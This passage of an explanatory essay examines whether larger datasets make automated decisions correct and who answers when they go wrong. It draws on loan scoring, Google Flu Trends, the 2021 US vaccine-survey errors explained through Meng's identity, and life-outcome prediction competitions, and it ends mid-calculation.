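# Whether more data makes automated decisions correct, and who answers when they are wrong

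## What an automated decision consists of, and what "enough data" means

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an event that software makes, or that a person makes based mainly on software's output. Banks use automated decisions to choose borrowers, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to select claims to check. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers run a program over past records, called training data, to find the rule that fits those records best. Organisations that rely on the output often give the size of the data as their reason for trusting it. That can be a good reason, depending on which part of the decision is likely to be wrong.

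### One loan decision, part by part

Suppose that a bank has 40,000 past loans on file, and that Dana, a new customer, applies for one. The figures are imaginary. The decision has six parts:

1. The people recorded. The file covers customers to whom the bank lent money. It has no repayment history for anyone the bank turned away.
2. The features, which are the facts about each person that the software uses: income, existing debts, years in the current job.
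3. The target, which is the recorded quantity that the system predicts. Here it is whether a borrower fell three months behind within two years.
4. The objective, a measure of success that people choose before training and that engineers tune the system to maximise. It might be accuracy in predicting the target, or profit.
5. The threshold, the predicted risk above which the bank says no.
6. The action: refuse, lend, lend less, or lend at a higher rate.

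When people speak of more data, they usually mean more rows, which hold the same facts about more borrowers of the same kind. Extra rows only help the bank estimate how the features relate to the target. If 400 past borrowers had roughly Dana's income, debts and job history, the bank has a fair idea how often such people fall behind. With 40,000, it has a very good idea, and it can split the group more finely without running out of cases. Extra columns add new features, such as whether rent payments arrived on time, which can separate people whom the old file grouped together.

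Much of the rest depends on choices, such as where to set the threshold. If a repaid loan earns the bank £500 and a default costs it £9,500, lending breaks even at a default risk p of 5%, where 500 × (1 − p) = 9,500 × p. A public lender that also counts a £500 benefit to every borrower who repays would break even at about 9.5%. If Dana's estimated risk is 7%, the bank refuses her and the public lender accepts her, using identical data. A bank can learn from its accounts what a default costs, but people have to decide whether to count the borrower's benefit.

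### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Random error comes from which borrowers happened to be in the file. Its usual size is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of similar borrowers and p is the share of them who fell behind. If p is 7%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 400 borrowers and 0.13 points with 40,000, so a hundred times as many records cuts the error to a tenth.

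Selection bias is error that arises because the people recorded differ from those left out. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to interview every applicant, turned away those who seemed risky, and never recorded why. Among applicants with Dana's features, 7% of those who got loans fell behind, but 12% would have done so if they had all received loans. Software has now replaced the interview, so the 12% figure applies to Dana. More records of past loans only make the bank more confident in the wrong figure, 7%. With its 9.5% threshold, the public lender approves the loan at 7% but would refuse it at 12%. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this bias can outweigh sample size.

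A wrong target causes errors at an earlier stage. The lender may care whether loans leave people better off but use repayment as a proxy, a substitute target that is easier to record. A borrower who skipped rent to repay the loan then counts as a success. Adding a million more rows with the same target would not correct this error.

Chance also limits what a bank can predict. Even if a bank knew that Dana's risk was exactly 12%, it could not tell whether she would be among the 12 in a hundred who fall behind, because that may depend on an illness or a layoff that has not happened yet. The predictive ceiling is the best accuracy any method could reach, given the chance involved. More rows of the same features bring a bank's predictions closer to the best those features allow, but only a new feature can raise that limit.

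A standard identity puts the pieces side by side. Let Y be 1 if the borrower falls behind and 0 if not, let p be the true risk and p̂ the estimate. The average squared error of the prediction is then

E(Y − p̂)² = p(1 − p) + (E p̂ − p)² + Var(p̂),

or chance, plus bias squared, plus random error. Only the last term falls as rows accumulate. In Dana's case the bias squared is 0.0025 and the random error with 400 similar borrowers is about 0.00016, so multiplying the file by a hundred removes around 6% of the two combined. (A wrong target does not appear in the sum at all, because Y is already the wrong thing.)

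A different kind of data can correct selection bias. The bank could lend to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse, and count how many repay. This would cost money, but the bank would learn more about Dana's risk than it would from another million loans to applicants it would approve anyway.

### The case for quantity

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, published in March 2009 by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, is probably the best argument for sheer volume. One of them remembered being excited, as an undergraduate, to have a collection of one million English words. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text contained misspellings and broken sentences, but the three judged that the millionfold increase in size outweighed these flaws. They reported that simple models with a lot of data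 beat elaborate models with less in translation and speech recognition.

Their neatest example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that cuts an unwanted object out of a picture and fills the hole with pixels from other pictures. The program gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but did quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues called this "a threshold of sufficient data". They reasoned that possible sentences and pictures are practically endless, but people care about only a finite number of distinctions between them, so a big enough collection comes close to covering what anyone needs. MIT Technology Review's *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibilities* describes a talk in which Norvig made the same point, saying that with enough data even the worst translation algorithm far outperformed anything trained on a smaller set. The later gains from training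 large AI models on ever more text follow the same pattern.

This is strong evidence, and critics of big data sometimes pass over it too quickly. But the three themselves said that it depends on having records of good answers already. People translate documents and transcribe speech every day for their own purposes, which produces many such records, and what the system learns to predict is very nearly the thing that matters. For tasks without such records, someone has to label examples by hand, which is slow, and experts disagree about the labels. Loans fall somewhere in between, because the bank has outcomes only for the people it accepted, and those outcomes are only part of what a lender might care about.

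The year before, Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the magazine *Wired*, had gone much further. In *End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), he argued that with petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, scientists could stop building models and testing hypotheses. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." He pointed to Google, which ranked web pages by statistics on incoming links, without a theory of why one page is better than another. He also pointed to the biologist Craig Venter, who found thousands of unknown species of bacteria by sequencing DNA from seawater and air, but learned almost nothing else about them.

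Both examples are about finding things. A decision adds an action, and then correlation can mislead badly. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes how eBay, in some years, spent $20 million on advertisements above Google's search results and estimated the resulting profit at about $240 million. Economists then ran large field experiments and found that advertisements tied to brand keywords had no measurable short-term benefit. Advertising did win over some new and infrequent users, but the effect among frequent users cancelled that gain and left average returns negative. eBay had plenty of data on what people bought after seeing an advertisement, but no comparison with what they would have bought anyway.

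### The early critique

The best-known reply to Anderson, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012), argues that numbers need interpretation. A researcher has to decide what to count, what to discard as noise and what the result means, however large the dataset is. Very large datasets also create a problem, because among enough variables some will correlate by chance. The paper cites a demonstration in which data mining found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh.

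boyd and Crawford's main example was Twitter, which scholars liked because its data were easy to get. News coverage of the resulting studies emphasized how many millions of "people" they covered. But Twitter's users are not representative of the general population, some of them run several accounts, some accounts are automated, and by the company's own figures 40% of active users signed in only to read. Most researchers also worked from a feed of roughly 10% or 1% of public messages, without knowing how the company had chosen them. In the terms of the loan example, these are all problems with the people recorded, and collecting another hundred million tweets would not fix them. boyd and Crawford wanted the size of a dataset to fit the question, and did not conclude that small datasets are better in general.

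For some tasks, the critique apparently matters little in practice. Katsikopoulos and Canellas accept that complex algorithms succeed with images and speech. But in their review of attempts to predict human behaviour, complex methods were not consistently more accurate than simple rules of thumb, and did worse at predicting elections, profiling criminals and granting bail. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the condition stated by Halevy and colleagues.

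### Google Flu Trends

The most famous test of the early optimism was a system Google built to estimate flu levels from web searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers hoped to get the same number sooner, so they looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity best tracked the CDC's figures.

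The 50 million was a count of candidate features, and the engineers had only 1,152 data points on flu to fit them to. With that many candidates, plenty will match the flu data by coincidence or because they share its season. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season, and Google revised it.

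The revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They were more than 50% above the true level in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in the next season, more than double the CDC's figure. Their average error over the test period was 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for a plain projection from the CDC's own older reports. One likely cause is that Google kept changing its search page, for instance by suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Such changes would alter people's searches for reasons unrelated to flu, so the fitted rule would no longer hold.

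Combining the searches with the CDC's reports gave the lowest average error, 0.232, so the search data did hold useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues measured these errors. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to a comment on their work, they wrote that other big data projects need not have the same problems.

Critics have since turned from research methods to government and public policy. In *Revisiting big data optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) name bias, measurement error and over-reliance on prediction as persistent faults. They think the results can be unfair and opaque, especially where automated decisions replace human judgment. Their diagnosis is close to the one from 2012, but their remedy is more political. They want less short-term optimisation and more "participatory oversight" by the people the systems affect.

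### When data are sufficient

Both sides of this argument talk about "enough data" without saying what it would be enough for. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a dataset as sufficient for a decision if the data, together with what the decision-maker already knows, determine which available option is best, whatever the truth turns out to be. This definition does not depend on the number of records.

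In symbols, the decision-maker picks an option x from a set X. An option is a list of quantities, and its cost is the weighted sum c·x = c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d. The unit costs c are unknown, but prior knowledge confines them to a set C. A dataset D = {q₁, …, q_N} is a list of measurements, each of which reveals one number, c·q. Then D is sufficient for C and X if there is a function X̂ such that

for every c in C: X̂(c·q₁, …, c·q_N) = argmin over x in X of c·x,

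where "argmin" means the set of options with the lowest cost. An equivalent test is easier to use: if two possible cost lists would produce identical measurements, they must also have the same best options. Otherwise the data leave the choice open.

A courier wants the faster of two routes to a hospital. Both cross the same bridge, then one follows the river road and the other the high street. If the bridge takes time b, the river road r and the high street h, the routes take b + r and b + h. The difference is r − h, which does not depend on b. Timing the bridge a million times could therefore tell the courier b to a fraction of a second, but it would not help in choosing a route.

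Suppose the courier times each of the other two legs on ten trips and finds that the river road averages 9 minutes and the high street 14, with times on each typically varying by 2 minutes. The standard error of the difference is √(4/10 + 4/10), or about 0.9 minutes, against a gap of 5, so twenty timings are enough to show that the river road is very probably faster. If the true gap were ten seconds, detecting it with any confidence would take more than a thousand timings of each leg, but choosing the slower one would hardly matter.

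The main theorem in the 2025 paper generalises the cancellation of b. It concerns the differences between all the options that could be best for some cost list in C. If C is open and convex (roughly, a solid region without dents or a hard edge), D is sufficient exactly when every one of these differences is a combination of the things measured. For the courier, the difference is (0, 1, −1) in the order bridge, river road, high street. Timings of the bridge supply only multiples of (1, 0, 0), none of which equals (0, 1, −1). If a ferry that avoids the bridge is added, b matters again, because the options no longer all include the bridge. Whether a dataset is sufficient therefore depends on the choice being made, and timings that are useless for one choice can be decisive for another.

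Bennouna and colleagues also simulate an employer choosing 20 of 100 candidates. The employer knows everyone's grades and years of experience, and an interview reveals a candidate's true value. When grades and experience predicted value closely, 8 interviews were enough to guarantee the best possible choice. When they predicted it less closely, the number rose to 24, then 31, then 52. All the interviews went to candidates in the middle, because the others were certain to be hired or certain to be rejected. Limiting hires from each experience group raised the largest number from 52 to 70. A longer version, *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a city planning a subway line, which needs costly ground surveys only along stretches that could change the route.

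The theorem covers linear problems, in which the total cost is a weighted sum, and it assumes exact measurements. The definition still works when measurements are slightly noisy, and the 2026 version extends the result to some problems with all-or-nothing choices. The theorem also makes a larger assumption, that everyone has already agreed what "cost" means and that each measurement measures that cost. A bank whose data covers the wrong people, or whose target is the wrong quantity, does not meet this assumption, and the theorem cannot help it discover this.

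### Who answers for a wrong decision

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability are different ways of answering for a mistake, and they are easily confused. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A person can be accountable to several groups at once, and boyd and Crawford list superiors, colleagues, research participants and the public. A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it, which usually requires that they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and a legislature can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong.

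Suppose the bank in the earlier example bought its scoring system from a software firm, which makes the firm the developer and the bank the deployer. An engineer at the firm notices that an update has made the system record some punctual payments as missed, but says nothing because a deadline is near. As a result, the bank refuses 300 people who should have had loans. Its head of lending had no way to spot the fault, but she is accountable because she has to explain the refusals to the regulator and take the consequences. The engineer is the one to blame. Suppose also that the law makes lenders compensate people they wrongly refuse, whoever caused the error. Then the bank is liable, and neither the engineer nor the head of lending owes the applicants compensation.

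If instead nobody had noticed the fault, and nobody reasonably could have, the head of lending would still have to explain and the bank would still have to pay, but it would no longer be obvious that anyone deserved blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about how often it really occurs.

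## A survey of 250,000 people a week that was less accurate than one of 1,000

The bank in the loan example never finds out whether its rejected applicants would have repaid. Likewise, survey researchers usually cannot find out how people who did not respond would have answered. Covid-19 vaccination in the United States was a rare exception, because the CDC published a running count of the doses that state and local offices reported giving. Anyone could compare a survey's estimate with the actual share of adults who had received a first dose.

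*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three surveys that ran between January and May 2021. The Delphi Group, a forecasting team at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its active users each day through their news feeds. About 250,000 people a week answered. For the second, Household Pulse, the Census Bureau picked households at random from its master list of addresses and contacted them by text message and email. It could reach only the 81% or so for which it had a mobile number or email address. The smallest was a poll by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos. Ipsos recruits a standing panel by post from the postal service's list of addresses, and gives a tablet and internet access to members who have no connection at home.

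All three operators weighted the answers by counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily, but they did not all use the same groups.

| | Facebook survey | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 a round | about 1,000 a round |
| Weighted by | age, gender, state, some unspecified user attributes | age, sex, state, education, race, household size | age, gender, education, race, region, income, urban or rural area, party (in some rounds) |
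| Margin of error, mid-May | ±0.2 points | ±0.7 points | ±3 points |
| Actual error, mid-May | 17 points too high | 14 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

The CDC's count also has faults, mainly because reports arrive late. Bradley and colleagues used the version of 26 May, which included corrections for earlier weeks, and calculated how large each survey's error would be if the count were still 5% too high or too low. The error would be between 14 and 20 points for the Facebook survey, 11 and 17 for Household Pulse, and 1 and 7 for Axios–Ipsos. Errors of this size could matter because estimates at the time put herd immunity at 70–80% of the population. For a state near that level, 10 points could be the difference between containment and uncontrolled spread.

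### Why the worst estimate had the narrowest margin

Pollsters calculate a margin of error from random error alone. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of answers, p is the share who say yes, and d is the design effect, which adjusts for the extra variability from unequal weights. The margins in the table use this formula and the design effects that Bradley and colleagues report. For the Facebook survey, d was about 1.45 and p about 0.77, so 250,000 answers give a margin of roughly 0.2 points.

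The margin of error formula does not account for people who did not answer, so a larger sample can narrow the margin around a wrong figure, as with the bank's past loans. In mid-May, the Facebook estimate missed the CDC's figure by more than 80 times the estimate's margin of error. The Axios–Ipsos margin was wide enough to include the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who also worked on the vaccine study, had already published an equation that combines sample size and selection bias. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) starts from a population of N people. Y is 1 for a person who has had a dose and 0 for everyone else. R is 1 for a person whose answer is in the data and 0 for everyone else. The survey has n answers, so the average of R over the population is f = n/N.

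The survey's estimate is the number of people in the data who have had a dose, divided by n. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns it into avg(RY)/f, where "avg" is an average over the whole population. The error is the estimate minus the truth:

error = avg(RY)/f − avg(Y) = [avg(RY) − f × avg(Y)]/f.

The part in square brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, σ_R and σ_Y. Because R is always 0 or 1, σ_R is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these in gives

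error = ρ × √(f(1 − f))/f × σ_Y = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ_Y.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people who have had a dose are more likely to be in the data than people who haven't. The second factor measures how much of the population is missing, and is zero only when the data include everybody. The third measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, it is largest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly.

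In a population of ten, small enough to check by hand, five people have had a dose. A survey reaches four people, three of whom have had one, so it estimates 75% when the true figure is 50%. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.41, and 0.41 × √(6/4) × 0.5 is 0.25, the actual error.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however people got into it, as long as their answers are true. Random selection helps because it keeps ρ tiny. In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size. Substituting this into the equation cancels the N and leaves an error of about σ_Y/√n, so pollsters can normally ignore the size of the country. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ need not shrink as N grows. The error then depends on the fraction of the population in the data, and 250,000 people are only about a thousandth of American adults.

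Meng's own example is the 2016 presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls of the last few weeks together had answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng compared a large election survey with the final results and estimated a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. That is a very slight reluctance. If half of all voters supported Trump, it would mean that 0.95% of them answered, against 1.05% of everyone else. But with f at 1%, the second factor is √99, or about 9.95, and the size of the error is

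0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would typically be this far off. A random sample's average squared error is σ_Y²/n, so the effective size is σ_Y² divided by the squared error, which here is 0.25/0.0249², or about 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is about 0.06 points. For 400 it is about 5 points.

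The same calculation applies to the vaccine survey. About 62% of adults had had a first dose by mid-May, so σ_Y² is about 0.24. With an error of 17 points, the effective sample size is 0.24/0.17², or about 8. If the CDC's count was 5% off, it is between 6 and 12. The 250,000 does not appear in this calculation because the error already reflects any reduction due to sample size. The data defect correlation behind the error was only about 0.01. For Axios–Ipsos, an error of 4.2 points gives an effective sample size of around 135, and most of its earlier rounds were more accurate.

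### The operators' reply

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon, responded to an earlier draft of the vaccine study. They agreed that their vaccination estimates were systematically too high, but objected to judging the survey by this, because they did not think any one number could show whether a survey was fit for every purpose. They had designed theirs to catch sudden rises in symptoms within days, in particular cities and counties. A national poll of 1,000 people has too few respondents in most counties to do this. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone nearby who was sick closely tracked the states' official case numbers.

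Reinhart and Tibshirani's best evidence concerns ranking the states, which a government might do to decide where to send help. Bradley and colleagues had found that in late March the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 means the same order and around 0 means unrelated orders). Reinhart and Tibshirani answered that almost any survey would have had difficulty ranking the states that week, because their true rates all lay between about 20% and 40%. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the states' rates differed more, and the correlation had reached about 0.8. By summer, matching the survey would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000. The published version of the vaccine study also reports the improvement, giving a correlation of 0.78 in May. The same survey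 responses were therefore about as accurate as a random sample of eight people for estimating the national rate, but as accurate as a random sample of many thousands for ranking the states.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also questioned whether all of the error came from who answered. Meng's identity assumes that people answer truthfully, and some may have said that they were vaccinated when they were not. The Facebook survey and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had received the vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one reply among several. Unvaccinated people may find it easier to answer honestly when they can say that they know someone who is vaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani offered this only as a possibility, since nobody had tried both wordings on the same population. If they are right, some of the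 error that the data defect correlation attributes to selection is due to misreporting. The effective sample size would stay the same, because it depends only on the total error.

### Change over time

The error of the Facebook survey grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed with a simple model that the error can grow even if nobody's willingness to answer changes, so the growth doesn't prove that the survey was getting worse, which would matter to anyone using it to follow a trend. Half of the adults in the model are keen on vaccines. The other half are half as likely to have had a dose and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the keen group have had a dose, the true national rate is 15% and the survey's figure is 18%. When 80% of the keen group have had one, the true rate is 60% and the survey's figure is 72%. The error grows from 3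 points to 12, but the survey's figure is 1.2 times the true rate on both dates.

Later figures fit this explanation fairly well. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) covers the United States from 7 February to 15 May 2021. Over that period the CDC's vaccination rate rose from about 16% to 62%, and the Facebook survey's from about 21% to 77%. The survey's figure was 1.33 times the CDC's at the start and 1.24 times at the end, so its proportional bias stayed steady or even shrank a little.

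This partly defends the survey, but it weakens the advice that came with it. When the designers introduced the survey in 2020, they recommended that analysts focus on changes over time, because the errors would probably stay constant over short periods and cancel out. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels an error only if it is a constant number of points, not a constant ratio. Between February and May, the survey's figure rose by 56 points, while the true rate rose by 46.

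The survey measured weekly changes much better than it measured the level. Yang and colleagues found a median error of 0.7 points in the weekly change and an effective sample size of about 10,000, compared with 15 for the level. But the true rate rose by only about 3.3 points in an average week, so the error was about a fifth of the change, and even a random sample would have to be large to match that accuracy. A random sample's errors also vary in direction from week to week, so they tend to cancel out over longer periods. The survey's errors were mostly in the same direction, and by May they had added up to 10 points.

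The survey was good at showing when the pace of US vaccination changed. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Yang and colleagues analyzed both the survey's data and the CDC's with a statistical method for finding abrupt changes. It found four periods of change between January and November 2021. These overlapped in the two sources, and one was 9 to 14 April in both. A health official could have learned from the survey when vaccination was slowing down, but not how many people were still unvaccinated.

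Comparisons between groups were of middling accuracy. Among American adults, women were ahead of men by about 7 points in the CDC's data and 5 points in the survey. The effective sample size for this gap was about 2,000.

### India

Yang and colleagues mainly examined whether the same thing had happened in India, where about 25,000 people a week answered an international version of the survey, run by Facebook with the University of Maryland. Between May and September 2021, this survey overestimated the vaccination rate by an average of 37 percentage points, judged against the government's register of doses, and its effective sample size was typically 2.

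The Indian survey was wrong largely because its respondents were unrepresentative. Only 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, and 74% of respondents had a college education even after weighting, compared with 13% in the census. The data defect correlation was nevertheless smaller than in the American survey, about 0.004 compared with 0.008. The Indian error was larger because the survey's 25,000 respondents were a far smaller fraction of the adult population than the American survey's were, which makes the second factor in Meng's identity about seven times as big. This supports Reinhart and Tibshirani's complaint that the correlation alone is a poor measure of a survey's quality.

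The comparison survey's errors are perhaps more worrying, because the Indian polling organisation CVoter chose its sample at random. It telephoned about 2,700 people a week, and 55% responded, slightly more than the 50% for Axios–Ipsos. After weighting, its sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education and the share living in rural areas. Its estimates were still 14 points too high on average, with a typical effective sample size of 9. It was more accurate than the survey with nine times as many answers, but random selection had not prevented errors caused by people not responding.

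### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting works when the operator knows how the sample differs from the population, and the people who answered resemble those who did not in every other way that matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of adults are graduates, that 80% of graduates and 50% of everyone else have had a vaccine dose, and that graduates make up 60% of a survey's respondents. The raw estimate is 68%, but the true figure is 62%. Counting each graduate less and everyone else more, so that graduates make up 40% of the weighted total, lowers the estimate to 62%.

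Now suppose that vaccinated people in both groups were also more likely to answer, so that 90% of the graduates in the survey and 65% of the others report a dose. The same weights now give an estimate of 75%, which is 13 points too high even though the education mix is correct. Further adjustment for education can't fix this, and the survey has no information about the people who didn't answer.

The Facebook survey had faults of both kinds. Its operators did not weight by education or race, and in the weighted sample people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points, while Black and Asian adults made up only about half their proper share. In all three surveys, people without a degree were less likely to have had a dose, so weighting by education would probably have removed some of the error. But the Census Bureau did weight Household Pulse by education and race, and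 its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance explains part of this, because it is related both to getting vaccinated and to answering surveys. Response rates were also low, at 6–8% for Household Pulse and about 1% for the Facebook survey, according to their 2021 preprint.

Meng doubts that weights alone can fix such data. To make a self-selected sample as good as a random one, the weights would have to reduce the data defect correlation to about 1/√N, or 0.00007 for American voters. Weights are estimates, and their errors are typically much larger than that. Very unequal weights also make the result less stable.

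Weighting can still help. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared up to 50 German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official vaccination records and found that weights generally improved the estimates, but much error remained. For adults under 60, 29 of 34 surveys differed from the records by more than chance would explain, and the median error was 9.8 points. Surveys that combined random sampling with a choice of ways to answer, such as on paper or online, did best in this age group, with a typical error of 4 points.

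A reliable outside figure can correct a survey better than demographic weights can. Yang and colleagues corrected the American Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy using the official vaccination rate and the relationship between vaccination and hesitancy in the Axios–Ipsos polls. The median error fell from 13 points to 1. There is no official count of hesitant people, so the benchmark for this test came from a model of the same Axios–Ipsos polls, which probably makes the correction look more accurate than it was.

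### Warnings and published figures

The operators of the Facebook survey had said that they meant it for comparisons across time, places and groups, and that readers should treat its point estimates with caution. A point estimate is a single figure for a level, such as the share of adults who have had a dose. Bradley and colleagues note that the operators still reported point estimates of vaccine uptake in their own publications. The Census Bureau described Household Pulse as experimental, and the CDC had noted that the survey's vaccination figures differed from its own.

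Much less is known about what officials did with the numbers. The only official use of the survey's data that Reinhart and Tibshirani document is in forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths, which several teams, including their own, sent to a hub sponsored by the CDC. Forecasting is close to what they built the survey for, and this use does not show that any official acted on the inflated vaccination rate. Researchers also used the survey to study infection risk and in-person schooling, after a related team had compared its schooling data with two datasets collected directly from school districts and found good agreement.

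The operators explained themselves publicly and in detail, but accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences, and a reader who had relied on the 77% figure could not. The CDC's public count offered a simple check, yet none of the three operators used it to adjust or assess their vaccination estimates. If the Facebook survey's operators had printed that count beside their own figure each week, even with its late reports, readers would have seen roughly how large the error was, which they could not learn from general advice to be cautious.

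## Predicting births from the records of a whole population

The vaccine surveys went wrong largely because of who answered them. Government records that cover all residents have much less of this problem, so they are a good test of whether more data improves predictions when almost nobody is missing. In 2024, researchers used the Dutch government's records to predict which adults would have a child within three years. They also made predictions from a survey with usable answers from 1,382 people. The predictions from the government records, which covered nearly 6 million people, were no better than those from the survey.

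### The Fragile Families Challenge

An earlier competition in the United States had made social scientists doubt that anyone could predict such events well. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visited the families' homes.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report how well 160 teams could predict what happened to a group of families. The teams had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families they also had six outcomes from age 15, including the child's grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. They had to predict these outcomes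 for the other families. The organisers scored the entries on a holdout set, a group of records kept out of training, to test whether a rule works on new people or merely fits the people it came from.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions)/(sum of squared errors from giving everyone the training average),

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse, and it beat many of the entries. Three of its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams' methods differed widely, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth.

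Sara McLanahan, a co-organiser, said in an announcement from Princeton's school of public and international affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. In a follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and found signs of both. The best algorithm had predicted that a boy called Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her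 ready for school each morning when she was small. The survey could have asked about such help but had not. The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much overall.

Lundberg and colleagues separate irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data, from learning error, which more rows can reduce. As in the loan example, new columns can lower irreducible error, but they can also make learning harder because fewer people share each combination of facts. The teams predicting grades had 2,121 children to learn from and six times as many variables as children, so learning error may well have been large. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) lists small samples among the explanations researchers had offered for the poor results. Researchers could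 test that explanation with millions of records.

### The Dutch competition

The new competition was called PreFer, for "Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands". Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict*. Teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict whether each resident aged 18 to 45 would have at least one new child in 2021–2023. Births suit such a test because there is little doubt about whether one has happened. They are also what the researchers want to predict, so a poor proxy cannot explain the errors.

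The registers covered 5.9 million people in this age range. They hold records on income, wealth, education, jobs, benefits and housing, many going back to the 1990s, and they link people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs because they considered them too sensitive. About 4 million people were in the training set and more than 1 million in the final holdout set.

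The survey came from the LISS panel, whose members Statistics Netherlands originally drew at random from the population register. It had more than 30,000 variables, including measures of health, values, personality and plans for children. But about a tenth of the panel drops out each year. Of 6,877 members in the right age range, the organisers could establish the outcome for only 1,382, 987 in the training set and 395 in the holdout set. In both datasets, they put each household entirely in either the training set or the holdout set, so that a model could not learn one partner's outcome and apply it to the other.

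In the survey part, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models. Twelve teams then worked on the registers and produced 11 valid models. One team won both parts with boosted decision trees. This well-established method adds up many small sets of yes-or-no splits, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team's register model used only about 100 variables, which the team picked by hand.

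Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. The other turned each person's records into a biography of roughly three pages and trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from it. Both came close to the winner without beating it. The second team credited its score mainly to a decision-tree model's prediction, which it had inserted into each biography. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even in 2024, and time on the secure computer was short, so the result is little evidence of how well far larger models could now predict from the same records.

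### People found, missed and wrongly flagged

The best register model was right about 87% of people. That sounds good, but only 15% of them had a child, so a rule that predicted no child for anybody would have been right about 85%. The organisers therefore used a score based on two other measures. Of the people whom a model flags as future parents, precision is the share who do have a child. Of all the people who have a child, recall is the share whom the model flagged. For the best register model, precision was 55% and recall was 64%. The F1 score combines them:

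F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64/(0.55 + 0.64) ≈ 0.59.

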